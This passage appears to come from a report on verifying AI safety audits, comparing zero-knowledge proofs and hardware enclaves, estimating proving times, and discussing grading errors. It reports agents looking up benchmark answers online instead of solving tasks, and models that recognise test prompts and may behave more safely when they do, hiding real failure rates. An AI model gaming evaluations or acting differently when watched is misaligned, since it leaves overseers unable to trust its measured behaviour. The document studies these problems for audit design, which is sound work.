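In the first row, the model took less than a tenth of a second to answer, and the proof took about 1,560 times as long. The zkLLMPoT figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately and added them up instead of producing one complete proof.

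Even so, some audits are already practical. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the results of 1,000 short test items at 131 seconds each would take 36 hours on one GPU, plus about half an hour for the commitment, which later audits can reuse. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 45 days, or a day and a half on 30 GPUs. Agent runs take much longer to prove. Those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about 115,000 tokens, so proving one would take more than eight hours at the same speed, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

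These proving times may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues list one vendor, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times the speed reported for zkLLM, and Attestable's model is more than twice as large. If others can reproduce the result, it would change the conclusion about agents. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer so that several machines can share the work. For a model the size of GPT-2, Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes one layer at a time and two minutes with 12 GPUs.

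Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then opens only those along a selected path for inspection. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. But each inspection reveals some of the model's parameters, and checking a sample gives less certainty than checking everything.

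For most commercial audits an enclave seems the better choice, since it slows the model by a few percent, while a full proof takes a thousand times as long to produce as the answer. Proofs make more sense where the parties don't trust the same chip makers, as in the agreement between rival states that Brundage and colleagues envision for their highest assurance level. Proofs also keep the auditor from reusing test questions. In zkLLMPoT the developer sees every item, whereas an enclave can keep the questions secret for later audits.

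The order of the steps is also essential. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that if a developer knows the test data before committing to a model, a valid proof can certify accuracy above 99% for a model that scores below 30% on fresh data. Using test data that is independent of the model and its training prevents this.

### A genuine score on the wrong test

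A cheaper way to prove that a test took place does not show that the test measures safety. Some of the bias audits in New York used randomly generated scores. An enclave could run such an audit correctly and sign the result, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the arithmetic, but neither would show how the software treats real applicants. Petri has the same limitation if its situations leave out the one that matters.

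The quality-label experiment gives an idea of how much signed results help. In its middle market, where a third of the bad systems passed the accuracy test, a system that passed had a 67% chance of being good. If half the developers whose bad systems failed lied and claimed a pass, a system with a claimed pass would have only a 50% chance of being good. Signed results would prevent those lies and bring the chance back up to 67%. Raising it further would take a better test, and one that only a tenth of bad systems passed would raise it to 87%.

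Signing scores in hardware also doesn't catch ordinary mistakes, because hardware that faithfully runs a faulty grader will sign the wrong score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found four errors in the grading and cost figures of public leaderboards. Three were on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers confirmed them. On another benchmark, correcting the grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Kapoor and colleagues had already checked their own logs and found some agents looking up the answers online instead of solving the tasks. The four grading and cost errors were found using public records, and outsiders have less chance of finding such errors in a secret test.

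A newer problem is that models can often detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could pick out the test more than 70% of the time. Double-blind testing doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has to process the questions that are hidden from the developer.

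It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and others in which adding or removing such remarks made little difference to behaviour. The size and direction of the effect vary between models.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more trials will not correct the result. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real cases but recognises 70% of test items and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured failure rate will be about 0.3%, and 30,000 trials will only measure that wrong figure more precisely. More realistic tests might help, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new situations and other changes intended to make its tests more realistic. For now, an auditor may have to refuse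 to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's reporting in which an outside evaluator did so because the model seemed to recognise the test.
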